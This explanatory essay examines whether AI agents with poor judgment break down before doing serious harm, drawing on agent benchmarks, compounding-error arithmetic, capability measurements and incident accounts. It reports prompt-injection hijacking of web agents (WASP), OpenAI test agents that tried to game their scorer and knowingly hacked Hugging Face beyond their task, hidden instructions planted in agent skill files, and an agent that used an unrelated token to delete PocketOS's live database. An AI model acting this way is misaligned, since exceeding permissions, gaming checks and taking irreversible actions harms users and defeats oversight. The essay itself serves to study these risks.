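# Do AI agents with poor judgment fail harmlessly before they can cause a catastrophe?

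## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The programmer Simon Willison describes an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, uses a compatible definition. Nearly half of the tool use in the study was software engineering; the rest included finance, customer service and patient records. Some agents operate such tools well but are poor at foreseeing what the tools will do. An agent like that might seem dangerous, or it might seem so error-prone that it would fail at something small long before it could do large harm.

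Suppose a design studio's file server is 97% full, and someone tells an agent to free some space. The agent can't access the disk directly, so it writes a command, called a tool call. Software called the scaffold passes the command to the server and returns the server's output as text. The scaffold also gives the model its tools, its memory and its permissions (what its commands may do).

The afternoon could end in several ways. The agent might list the folders, misread the listing, and repeat this until the scaffold stops it, with the disk still 97% full. This is a harmless failure, meaning a run that ends without finishing its task and without lasting damage. Or the agent might try to delete a folder of temporary files but delete the one next to it, which holds the only copy of a client's project. Or it might correctly work out that the largest folder on the server is the one where the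 whole studio keeps its work, and delete that without any mistake in the command. Disk use would then fall to 4%, so the agent would literally have done what it was there to do.

The last ending needed no more steps than the second, but it did need broader permissions. With a login that covered only temporary files, the same command would have returned an error message and the studio would still have its work. An agent's reach is how much a single action can damage, given the permissions behind it. The same model's reach can be limited to a folder at one company and extend to a data centre at another.

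*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, divides the idea more finely. It rewrites scenarios to make them riskier in six separate ways. Two are close to reach: how many people or things an action touches directly, and how much else depends on the thing it touches. Another is oversight, meaning whether anyone can intercept the action before it takes effect. Removing oversight made 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe. Some of these cases probably became unsafe because the models acted much as they had before, but nothing was left to catch the action.

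### Judgment and execution skill

Judgment, which some writers call consequence modeling, is the ability to foresee what an action will do and to hold back when the result would be bad. Execution skill is the ability to carry out the steps of a task correctly, whether or not the task is wise. The agent that emptied the server had plenty of execution skill, which the agent that went round in circles lacked.

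*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives a measured example of skill without judgment. It uses logged runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test in which models operate simulated services such as a file system or a trading account. The leaderboard checks the state of the service after each of the user's turns and ignores any extra calls along the way. The paper replays the runs and counts the destructive calls that nobody asked for. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, passed 77.0% of the 200 basic conversations, ahead of Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 71.5%. It also made 48 unrequested destructive calls, while Sonnet made 17. If a conversation with such a call counts as a failure, Sonnet leads by 69.0% to 62.5%. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made another 104 such calls in a separate, harder set of 200 conversations, in which the testers withheld a function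 the task needed. Models in that set often called a destructive function in place of the missing one.

An agent can also be more careful but complete fewer tasks. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter open model and tested them in a simulated online shop. One version learned from pairs of good and bad next moves. Across 547 shopping tasks, it paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 5 times, compared with 24 times for a control version given the same amount of ordinary training. The careful version completed 67.1% of the tasks, and the control completed 83.7%.

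That example is weaker than it looks because a model can learn the habit of asking first without foreseeing anything. A low count of destructive calls can also mislead because it doesn't distinguish restraint from inability. Phi-4-mini, a third small model, made no destructive calls in *CAREFUL-Bench* because the leaderboard's software could not find a valid tool call in any of its answers.

An agent can also recognize a risk and still take it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents scored almost perfectly when asked about risks in the abstract. But when they were put in situations whose risks they could identify, they tended to take the risky action, and passed only 13.3% of those tests on average. Newer agents may do better, but Shang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. Models that identified a risk in their written reasoning acted more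 safely than those that did not, but not always safely. So "poor judgment" covers both an agent that never sees the problem and one that mentions it and goes ahead.

The agents at issue here mean no harm and do not seek power, unlike the systems in much of the writing about AI risk, which gather resources or evade shutdown to pursue their own goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes mistakes from misuse, in which a person directs the AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, a short sequence of outputs causes harm that the AI did not know it would cause. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. The agents discussed here do not fit this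 category perfectly, because the paper interprets "knowingly" so broadly that an agent that mentions a risk and proceeds would probably count as misaligned, even though it would not be seeking power.

Shah and colleagues also judge severe harm from mistakes to be "significantly less likely" than severe harm from the other two. Their reason is that ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary and already keeps severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, not that weak agents break down. The measures they list include keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, a decision that people make and can get wrong.

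Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe harm without intent in another way in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models on the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, where the model goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned and acted. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also observe that running the model again can often fix such failures, which is true of a wrong exam answer but would not restore the studio's emptied server.

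### What a tool call does to the world

Whether a second run is possible depends on the call. Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools by their effects. Some calls only read information, such as searching a catalogue or listing the day's meetings. (Their scheme labels pure calculation separately, such as turning "next Friday" into a date, but for practical purposes it belongs here.) Other calls change something that a later call can correct, such as moving a meeting or putting an item in a shopping cart. Nobody can take back the remaining calls, which delete data, reach other people or move money.

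Sending an email cannot be undone, even though it deletes nothing and only adds a message to the mailbox. Kovalenko and Redchych classify it this way because they judge calls by their consequences, and here the consequence is that other people have read the message. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, restoring a situation exactly requires three things: someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Deleting a sent message can meet the first two conditions but never the third. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note that a filter can catch a chatbot's harmful sentence, but an agent that has already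 sent an email cannot be "unfiltered".

A destructive action, then, is one whose harmful effect nobody can undo, or only at great cost. The definition needs the word "harmful". An email that the user wanted is irreversible and perfectly fine, and the same email to the wrong client may be a disaster. (In their counts, Kovalenko and Redchych call every irreversible call destructive, wanted or not, which is why the unrequested ones are the figure to watch.)

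Some actions are hard to classify. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, two people and two language models labelled 49 functions that change something, and all four agreed on 38. Both models counted overwriting a file's contents as deletion, but neither person did. Sometimes the answer depends on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened them. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Restoring from a backup can also destroy work. When a second person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased that person's work in every trial.

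Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 62.1% as changing nothing and 21.5% as irreversible. These labels are drafts and not very reliable. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, the new ratings matched the catalogue for only 75 and were mostly more severe where they differed. Anthropic studied 998,481 actual tool calls, and Claude classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. The 21.5% and 0.8% figures are compatible because the first is a share of available tools and the second is a share of the calls agents made.

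An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for deciding which actions deserve extra checking, gives the example of two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. One is a search, which the agent can repeat, and the other is a money transfer that nobody can reverse.

### From a lost file to a catastrophe

Irreversible harm also varies widely in scale. At the low end is a lost file, which sets somebody back a day or a week. A more serious harm is the ruin of a firm, a possibility the software company PocketOS faced after an agent deleted its data. Worse still is an outage that spreads through a whole sector because many hospitals or banks depend on one system that fails. The most serious harm is mass death.

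Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to a society, so the ruin of a single firm does not qualify. Some sector-wide outages would. Two weeks without power in winter would count because it could kill a great many people, while two days without card payments would be only a temporary hardship. Most known accidents with agents were less severe than a catastrophe, so a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about catastrophes from them.

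California has put numbers on the idea. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Size alone does not satisfy the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

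- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A plain accident fits the statute's list poorly. Suppose an agent with full permissions on a hospital network deletes the wrong database and sixty patients die. That is enough deaths to qualify, but the agent helped nobody build a weapon, murder requires malice, and the list does not include negligent killing. The statute does not define "cyberattack", though the word normally implies an attacker. Evasion of control might cover an agent that ignored an order to stop, but would hardly cover one that used the access it had. The legislature did consider accidents, at least loosely, since its findings refer to "malicious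 uses and malfunctions". The law also applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes many of the weaker models that people run as agents.

The figures are still a useful yardstick, but they are low. A single large company could lose $1 billion in property, which would pass the law's threshold even though the loss fell on only one firm.

### The argument and the reply

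On one view, poor judgment is fairly safe because an agent that cannot foresee a disaster would also make too many errors to complete the long series of correct steps needed to cause one. It would stall or break something small first, and people who saw this would not trust it with anything dangerous.

The reply is that an agent can fail at nearly all useful work, which takes many correct tool calls, and still do something destructive, which often takes only one. How much damage that call does depends on the agent's permissions, which people may grant to a weak agent as easily as to a strong one.

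## The case that weak agents break down first

The claim that weak agents break down before they can do great harm depends on four premises:

1. Harm on the scale of a catastrophe takes many correct steps.
2. Errors compound, so an agent that makes them often will rarely get through many steps.
3. Poor foresight and poor execution share a cause, so an agent with one usually has the other.
4. Most of the errors that such an agent makes land on nothing important.

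An agent trying to black out a region for two weeks in winter could not do it with one bad command, because operators notice when part of a grid fails and start restoring it at once. The agent would have to reach many separate control systems and keep disrupting them faster than engineers could repair them. Harm that people can repair as it happens takes sustained effort to inflict. It is less obvious that an agent would need many steps to cause harm that happens all at once, if a single action can do enough damage.

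The idea of a shared cause is that judgment and execution both draw on knowledge of how things work. An agent can't empty a backup server without finding out which machine holds the backups, and once it knows that, it is well placed to see what emptying the machine would mean. An agent that misreads the list of machines will get both wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a remark in this spirit, that agents trained on one narrow objective will be more ineffective than dangerous. Such an agent would know little about the people and systems outside its objective, and it would keep running into things it did not expect. (They also argue that people would not deploy an agent like that anywhere important, which is a separate claim.)

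Judgment and competence are less closely linked than they seem. Llama-xLAM-2-8B beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the basic conversations in *CAREFUL-Bench* while making far more unrequested destructive calls. Shared knowledge can only explain why foresight and execution would rise and fall together, not why an agent that foresees a risk would hold back.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic studied looked irreversible, so if an agent's errors were spread evenly across its calls, fewer than one in a hundred would be irreversible. But errors aren't spread evenly. The models in *CAREFUL-Bench* often called a destructive function when the one they needed was missing, so an agent that is stuck may be more likely than usual to do something destructive.

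### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step completes five steps without error 59% of the time, ten steps 35%, twenty steps about 12%, and fifty steps about 0.5%.

This is a strong barrier to long sequences, but it weakens quickly as agents improve. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would look only a little better on any single step than one that succeeds at 90%, but it would finish a twenty-step sequence 82% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

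The formula also treats every error as fatal. An agent sees the result of each call, so it can often notice a mistake and try again. If it notices half of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once, again with a 90% chance of success, its effective reliability is 94.5% per step. It then finishes twenty steps 32% of the time instead of 12%. If it notices every mistake, it finishes 82% of the time. This kind of recovery needs no foresight, because an error message is enough to prompt another attempt. An agent that is bad at predicting what a command will do could therefore still be good at getting it to run.

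### Agents that began to do harm and got lost

The best evidence for the argument comes from WASP, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent as it uses the web. Its developers ran working copies of a code-hosting site and an online forum. They gave each agent an easy task, such as adding a thumbs-up to a post, and planted instructions on the site to do something harmful. The 21 harmful goals included deleting the user's project, changing the email address on the user's account and making a stranger an owner of the code. Each agent faced 84 hijacking attempts.

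The developers used a language model to judge, from the record of each run, whether the agent had left its task to follow the planted instruction. A separate program then checked the site to see whether the harm had happened. Depending on the model and its scaffold, agents began to follow the instruction in 17% to 86% of attempts and completed the harmful goal in 0% to 17%.

Four of the setups show the gap. The last column gives each agent's success on a separate set of ordinary web tasks, which were harder than the errands:

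| Model | Began the harmful task | Completed it | Ordinary web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 of 84 | 2 of 84 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 84 | 1 of 84 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 84 | 5 of 84 | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 | 14 of 84 | 21% |

These agents clearly had poor judgment. Many of them set about deleting a project even though they could comment on it without doing so. Those agents were also bad at carrying out the deletion, as we would expect if weak agents break down first.

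To find out why, the developers reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand. Sometimes the agent dropped the harmful goal and returned to its assigned task. Often it got lost and clicked on unrelated things while its written reasoning still described the harmful goal. The developers called this "security through incompetence". They suspected that most realistic attacks require a series of actions without a mistake.

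The series did not have to be long, either. In one successful attack, GPT-4o changed an account's email address in about five moves. If five moves were typical, o1, which completed 14 of the 72 harmful tasks it began, would have succeeded at about 72% of its moves, counting it as a failure when the agent returned to its errand. An agent that reliable would complete a twenty-move task about once in 700 attempts. For web agents in early 2025, then, compounding error did protect against long harmful tasks.

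The developers warned that more capable agents might lose this protection. They were thinking mainly of o1, which was the best of the four at ordinary tasks and also completed the most harmful ones. One model is weak evidence for a trend. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini at ordinary tasks but completed one fewer harmful task, while Claude completed five harmful tasks despite its very low score on ordinary ones. (Claude had to operate a whole desktop and log in by itself, so that score partly reflects its scaffold.) Still, agents that get better at ordinary tasks will probably get better at harmful ones too, since both are sequences of clicks.

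Results from newer models suggest that the warning was right about competence but too pessimistic about the outcome. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, found that the original WASP attacks no longer work on recent models. They strengthened the attacks and tested 12 of the attack goals on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time, give or take 8 points, and a written warning in the agent's instructions cut this to 8%. The agent completed all of its ordinary tasks when it wasn't under attack. Those tasks were easy, but completing them all makes incompetence an unlikely explanation for the failed attacks. More likely, the agent recognized most of them and ignored them.

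That is a different protection with different weaknesses. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on a benchmark that, unlike WASP, does not require the agent to carry a goal through many steps. A fixed set of attacks never succeeded, but the best attacks from a second model, which had practised against a close relative of GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 97% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, resisted all the fixed attacks but gave in to 36% of those from an attacker trained against it. A cleverer attacker can gain a lot when attacks fail because the agent recognizes the trick, but gains little when they fail because the agent is clumsy.

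### Failures that differ from run to run

An agent might be competent at each step and still never accomplish anything terrible, because it does not stick to one purpose. The main evidence for this is *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias and variance.

In the paper, error equals bias squared plus variance, and "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a score of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

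The score is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. For example, a model with 40 points of total error, a quarter of it from variance, has 10 points of erratic error. A better model with 20 points of total error, 60% of it from variance, has 12 points of erratic error. The better model has half the total error but is slightly more erratic, even in absolute terms.

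Hägele and colleagues measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and a coding benchmark in which agents repair real software and automatic tests check the repairs. The researchers usually ran each task at least 30 times. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

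Incoherence might rise over longer runs only because harder problems take longer. So the researchers also compared runs on the same problem that took more actions than usual with those that took fewer. The longer runs were clearly more inconsistent, although both groups scored about the same.

Larger models showed the same pattern. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they failed no more consistently, or less so, though the trend was rather noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of increasing size to imitate a procedure that steadily minimizes a quantity. The larger ones imitated it better, and variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

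This supports the argument about weak agents mostly in the case of sustained destructive plans. An agent has to keep wanting roughly the same thing to carry out a forty-step plan, but not to commit a single destructive act. Variance may make such acts more likely, because an agent whose typical choice is harmless can still occasionally make a ruinous one. If an agent chose to wipe a disk in one run out of 500, a company that ran it 10,000 times would expect about 20 wiped disks, with no consistent purpose behind any of them. The industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect would not be harmless either.

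Even for sustained plans, the evidence that weak agents would fail is less direct than it looks, because the measurements compare separate runs and don't track whether an agent changes its aim within a run. An agent could pick a different wrong goal at the start of each run and pursue it efficiently to the end. Its errors would be almost entirely variance, but the plan in each run might still succeed. Real agents probably also lose track of their goals within long runs, as GPT-4o did on WASP, but a high incoherence score doesn't establish that.

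### How long a task agents can finish

The breakdown argument also assumes that agents with poor judgment can't finish long tasks. The best-known measurements of the task lengths AI agents can handle come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

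By the spring of 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably, and METR warned against trusting any reading above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November, has the newest measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

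The exact horizon lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, and even the low end is two days of skilled work.

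Such results are hard to reconcile with agents that make a fatal error on one step in ten. If a week-long task took 500 tool calls and any error ruined it, an agent would need to get each call right 99.86% of the time to succeed on half of its attempts. More likely, agents make many mistakes and fix them.

METR's data also cast doubt on the idea that failures occur at random during a task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. So whether GPT-5 finished a task depended heavily on which task it was. An average failure rate therefore doesn't show how likely an agent is to complete a particular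 destructive sequence, because the agent may succeed nearly every time if the sequence is within its abilities and never if it isn't.

Task length matters less than the formula suggests, at least over some of the range. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. A constant chance of a fatal error in each minute of work would not produce that plateau.

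These measurements cover the strongest models, but people also run plenty of weaker ones, and compounding error may still stop a small, cheap agent from completing anything long. The measurements do undermine the inference that an agent with poor judgment can't finish long tasks, because the strongest models seem to have gained much more in execution than in judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks require something closer to good taste in research than to foreseeing that a command will erase a company's files, so the comparison is only suggestive.

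METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the leading companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when their progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Much destructive work is also easy to check, since an agent can see at once whether a login worked or a file is gone. Staying ahead of engineers who are trying to restore a power grid depends more on the agents' weaker skills. If the breakdown argument still holds for the strongest agents, it is probably for harms like this, where capable people are fighting back.

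### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents kept up a harmful project for several days. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym and had intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. OpenAI gave the three investigators, who came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, access to about 1,300 records of individual runs.

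About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. Many had tasks that could not be solved because of an oversight, and they began to share ideas for fooling the program that would score them. Some thought they might find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent found working login credentials on July 10. By the following afternoon, others were running their own code on the company's servers, and by early July 12 they had reached private records. About 700 agents took part.

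This was a long sequence of difficult steps, and individual agents failed constantly. Several crashed their own machines while experimenting. Others made confident but wrong predictions about when the test system would next restart. The project survived because the agents shared what worked. The argument from compounding error applies when one agent has to get everything right by itself, but in a group, only one member needs to solve each step before the rest can carry on. If any one agent has a 2% chance of success at a step, and a hundred agents attempt it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

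The attack did not end because the agents broke down, either. Early on July 12 a large share of them stopped at once, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

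The records are fairly clear that the agents knew they were exceeding the limits of their task and carried on. Agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

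A few agents did hold back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another realized that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept exploring the company's systems. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. But such doubts rarely changed what agents did. The investigators searched all of their records for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

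The agents were much worse at understanding their own situation. Within hours of first making contact, they had worked out a general way to produce the answers they needed, but they did not use it because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They spent days attacking another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never turned on, so the simple cheat would have worked. Many had only a vague hope that the attack would turn up something useful. Their attempts to evade security mostly dealt with whatever was blocking their next move.

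So the agents mainly disregarded limits they had recognized. They also had little understanding of whether the attack would benefit them, and neither weakness stopped them. The records contain more evidence about whether the agents recognized that something was forbidden than about whether they foresaw the damage. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they checked some questions about intent on only 10 to 30 records.

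The case is strong evidence against the idea that poor judgment brings poor execution, but these were not weak agents. An unreleased OpenAI model that the company calls "highly persistent" did most of the work. A less capable model with the same disregard for limits might well have given up at the first login page.

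## The case that one correct tool call is enough

The attack on Hugging Face took hundreds of agents several days. Accidents are usually much quicker. In the cases that owners have described in public, a single agent typically did the damage within minutes while it was working on something else. The reply to the breakdown argument starts from accidents like these, and it has four steps:

1. A working system has far more broken states than working ones, so it is easier to break than to build.
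2. An accident needs no plan. The agent does not have to want the damage or keep any goal in view.
3. The tool supplies the competence. One delete command does what would otherwise take an expert.
4. Later errors cannot cancel an irreversible act. An agent that gets hopelessly lost after emptying a database has still emptied it.

### How near the broken states are

Suppose an online shop depends on 30 parts, such as a database, a payment service and a login page, and is open only when all 30 work. There are about 1.07 billion combinations of working and broken parts (2³⁰), and the shop is open in only one of them. A builder who gets each part right 90% of the time would open the shop on about 4% of attempts. An agent could close it by breaking any one of the 30 parts.

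Real systems keep spares, though. Suppose the shop has three copies of every part and needs only one of each. It is then open in about 1.8% of the combinations, so the broken ones still outnumber the working ones by more than 50 to 1. But no single fault can close the shop, because an agent would have to break all three copies of the same part. The number of broken states therefore proves less than it seems to, because the danger depends on whether a single action can reach one of them.

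Whether spare copies help depends on the tool as well as the system. They protect against faults that affect one copy at a time, but a powerful command can affect all of them at once. If all three copies of a database are in one storage account, for example, a command that deletes the account deletes every copy. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Powerful tools help less with building than with destroying. One call can create a storage volume as easily as another can delete it, but the new volume is empty, and no command can fill it with three months of customers' car reservations. This asymmetry is largest for things that build up slowly, such as customer records or an edited film, and nearly disappears for things a company can recreate from a script in ten minutes.

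### Why clumsiness is a weak protection

The hijacked agents on WASP often failed because they had to pursue a harmful goal over several steps and lost track of it. An agent can cause an accident without having a harmful goal. It may be trying to fix a login problem or tidy a folder, and the damage is a side effect of a step it takes to help.

The agent also needs little expertise, because other people have already built the necessary knowledge into the tool. A company's records may be spread over several disks in another company's data centre. Destroying them by hand would mean finding the right disks and knowing how the data is stored on them. The hosting company's software is designed to do all of that in response to one request, so that customers don't have to understand it. To send that request, an agent needs only the name of the storage and an access key.

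The order of errors matters too. In useful work, a mistake at step 18 can spoil the 17 good steps before it. But if an agent deletes something irreplaceable at step 2, crashing afterwards or repeating the same command until the scaffold stops it doesn't undo the harm. In a table of success rates, that run and a harmless failure would both appear as unfinished tasks.

An agent still needs a little competence, because the software has to accept its call. One that can't produce a valid command, like Phi-4-mini in *CAREFUL-Bench*, can't delete anything. A call is "correct" here if it's a valid command, even if it's completely wrong for the task.

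### Mediocre systems with too much access

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early version of this argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in 2023 soon after the release of GPT-4. In the near term, he was less worried about superintelligence than about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that are widely used and have access to the outside world. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, and power often depends on access. His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world with modest intelligence and a great deal of access he should never have had.

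That example depends entirely on the codes. It shows that a disaster doesn't require intelligence, but not how many things in the world work like nuclear codes. Marcus was thinking mostly of people who use AI to do harm on purpose, such as fraudsters and terrorists. His point about access applies equally to accidents, though he did not develop it that way.

The programmer Matthew Honnibal's essay *The Looming AI Clownpocalypse* is closer in spirit. According to a machine-written summary, AI Minor News Flash's *Are AI Agents Leading Us to a 'Foolish Apocalypse'?* (2026), the essay describes a security catastrophe that is caused by a string of basic, avoidable mistakes and requires no superintelligence. One mistake involves "skills", text files that teach an agent how to do a job. Someone can hide instructions in a skill that the agent will read but a person viewing the file in a browser won't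 see. A security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, planted instructions this way and pushed the skill to the top of a marketplace. That danger still involves an attacker, so the essay is mainly about how little expertise an attacker needs when everyone else is careless.

Other writers agree that mediocre systems could do enormous harm but expect it to build up gradually. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, worries about millions of small mistakes adding up to something massive. In *Slopworld 2035*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI that is dumber than people ruins humanity through hype, overconfidence and greed. Both arguments are about people relying on bad systems everywhere, and whether they are right doesn't depend on how much damage a single tool call can do.

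### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and keeping track of vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it went like this:

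1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the software that customers never see, when it came across login credentials that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from a hosting company called Railway.
3. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service, so it went looking for one.
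4. It found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it could also delete storage.
5. It sent Railway one request, which contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.

The volume held the live database. Railway's software deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds, without requiring confirmation.

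Crane published only the last command, so the number of tool calls is unknown. His account implies at least four: one that ran into the mismatch, one that searched the files, one that read the token and one that sent the request. Coding agents routinely make calls like the first three, which changed nothing. The chain is also short enough for a much weaker agent to complete. An agent that got each of the five steps right only 70% of the time would complete all five about once in six attempts.

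But a weaker agent might have stopped at the mismatched credentials, which would have been a harmless failure of the kind expected under the breakdown argument. Opus 4.6 reached the volume because it was resourceful enough to find another key. This case, like the Hugging Face attack, is therefore better evidence about capable agents with poor judgment than about agents that give up at the first obstacle.

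When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. It also cited a rule against running destructive commands in Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, that rule did not cover a hosting company's storage, and the agent applied it there only after the data was gone.

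Crane calls the reply a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more cautious, because a model writes such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it, and agents can write what they expect the user to want. An explanation written afterwards is not a record of why the agent acted. Still, a bad guess about the volume fits everything else known about the case. If the agent did guess wrong, it wiped out the company's backups because it hadn't found out where they were. That is a problem for the idea that foresight and execution depend on the same knowledge, which implies that an agent has to find out where the backups are before it can wipe them out.

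The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

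Within days, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reported that PocketOS had all of its data back. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case it loses a data centre, and those had survived. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

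The two companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. They agree that the agent's request took effect immediately. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's website, the company would have kept it for 48 hours and offered an undo button. Railway has since added a delay to the kind of request the agent used. The method of deletion, rather than the agent's skill, therefore determined whether the deletion could be undone.

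### Four other losses

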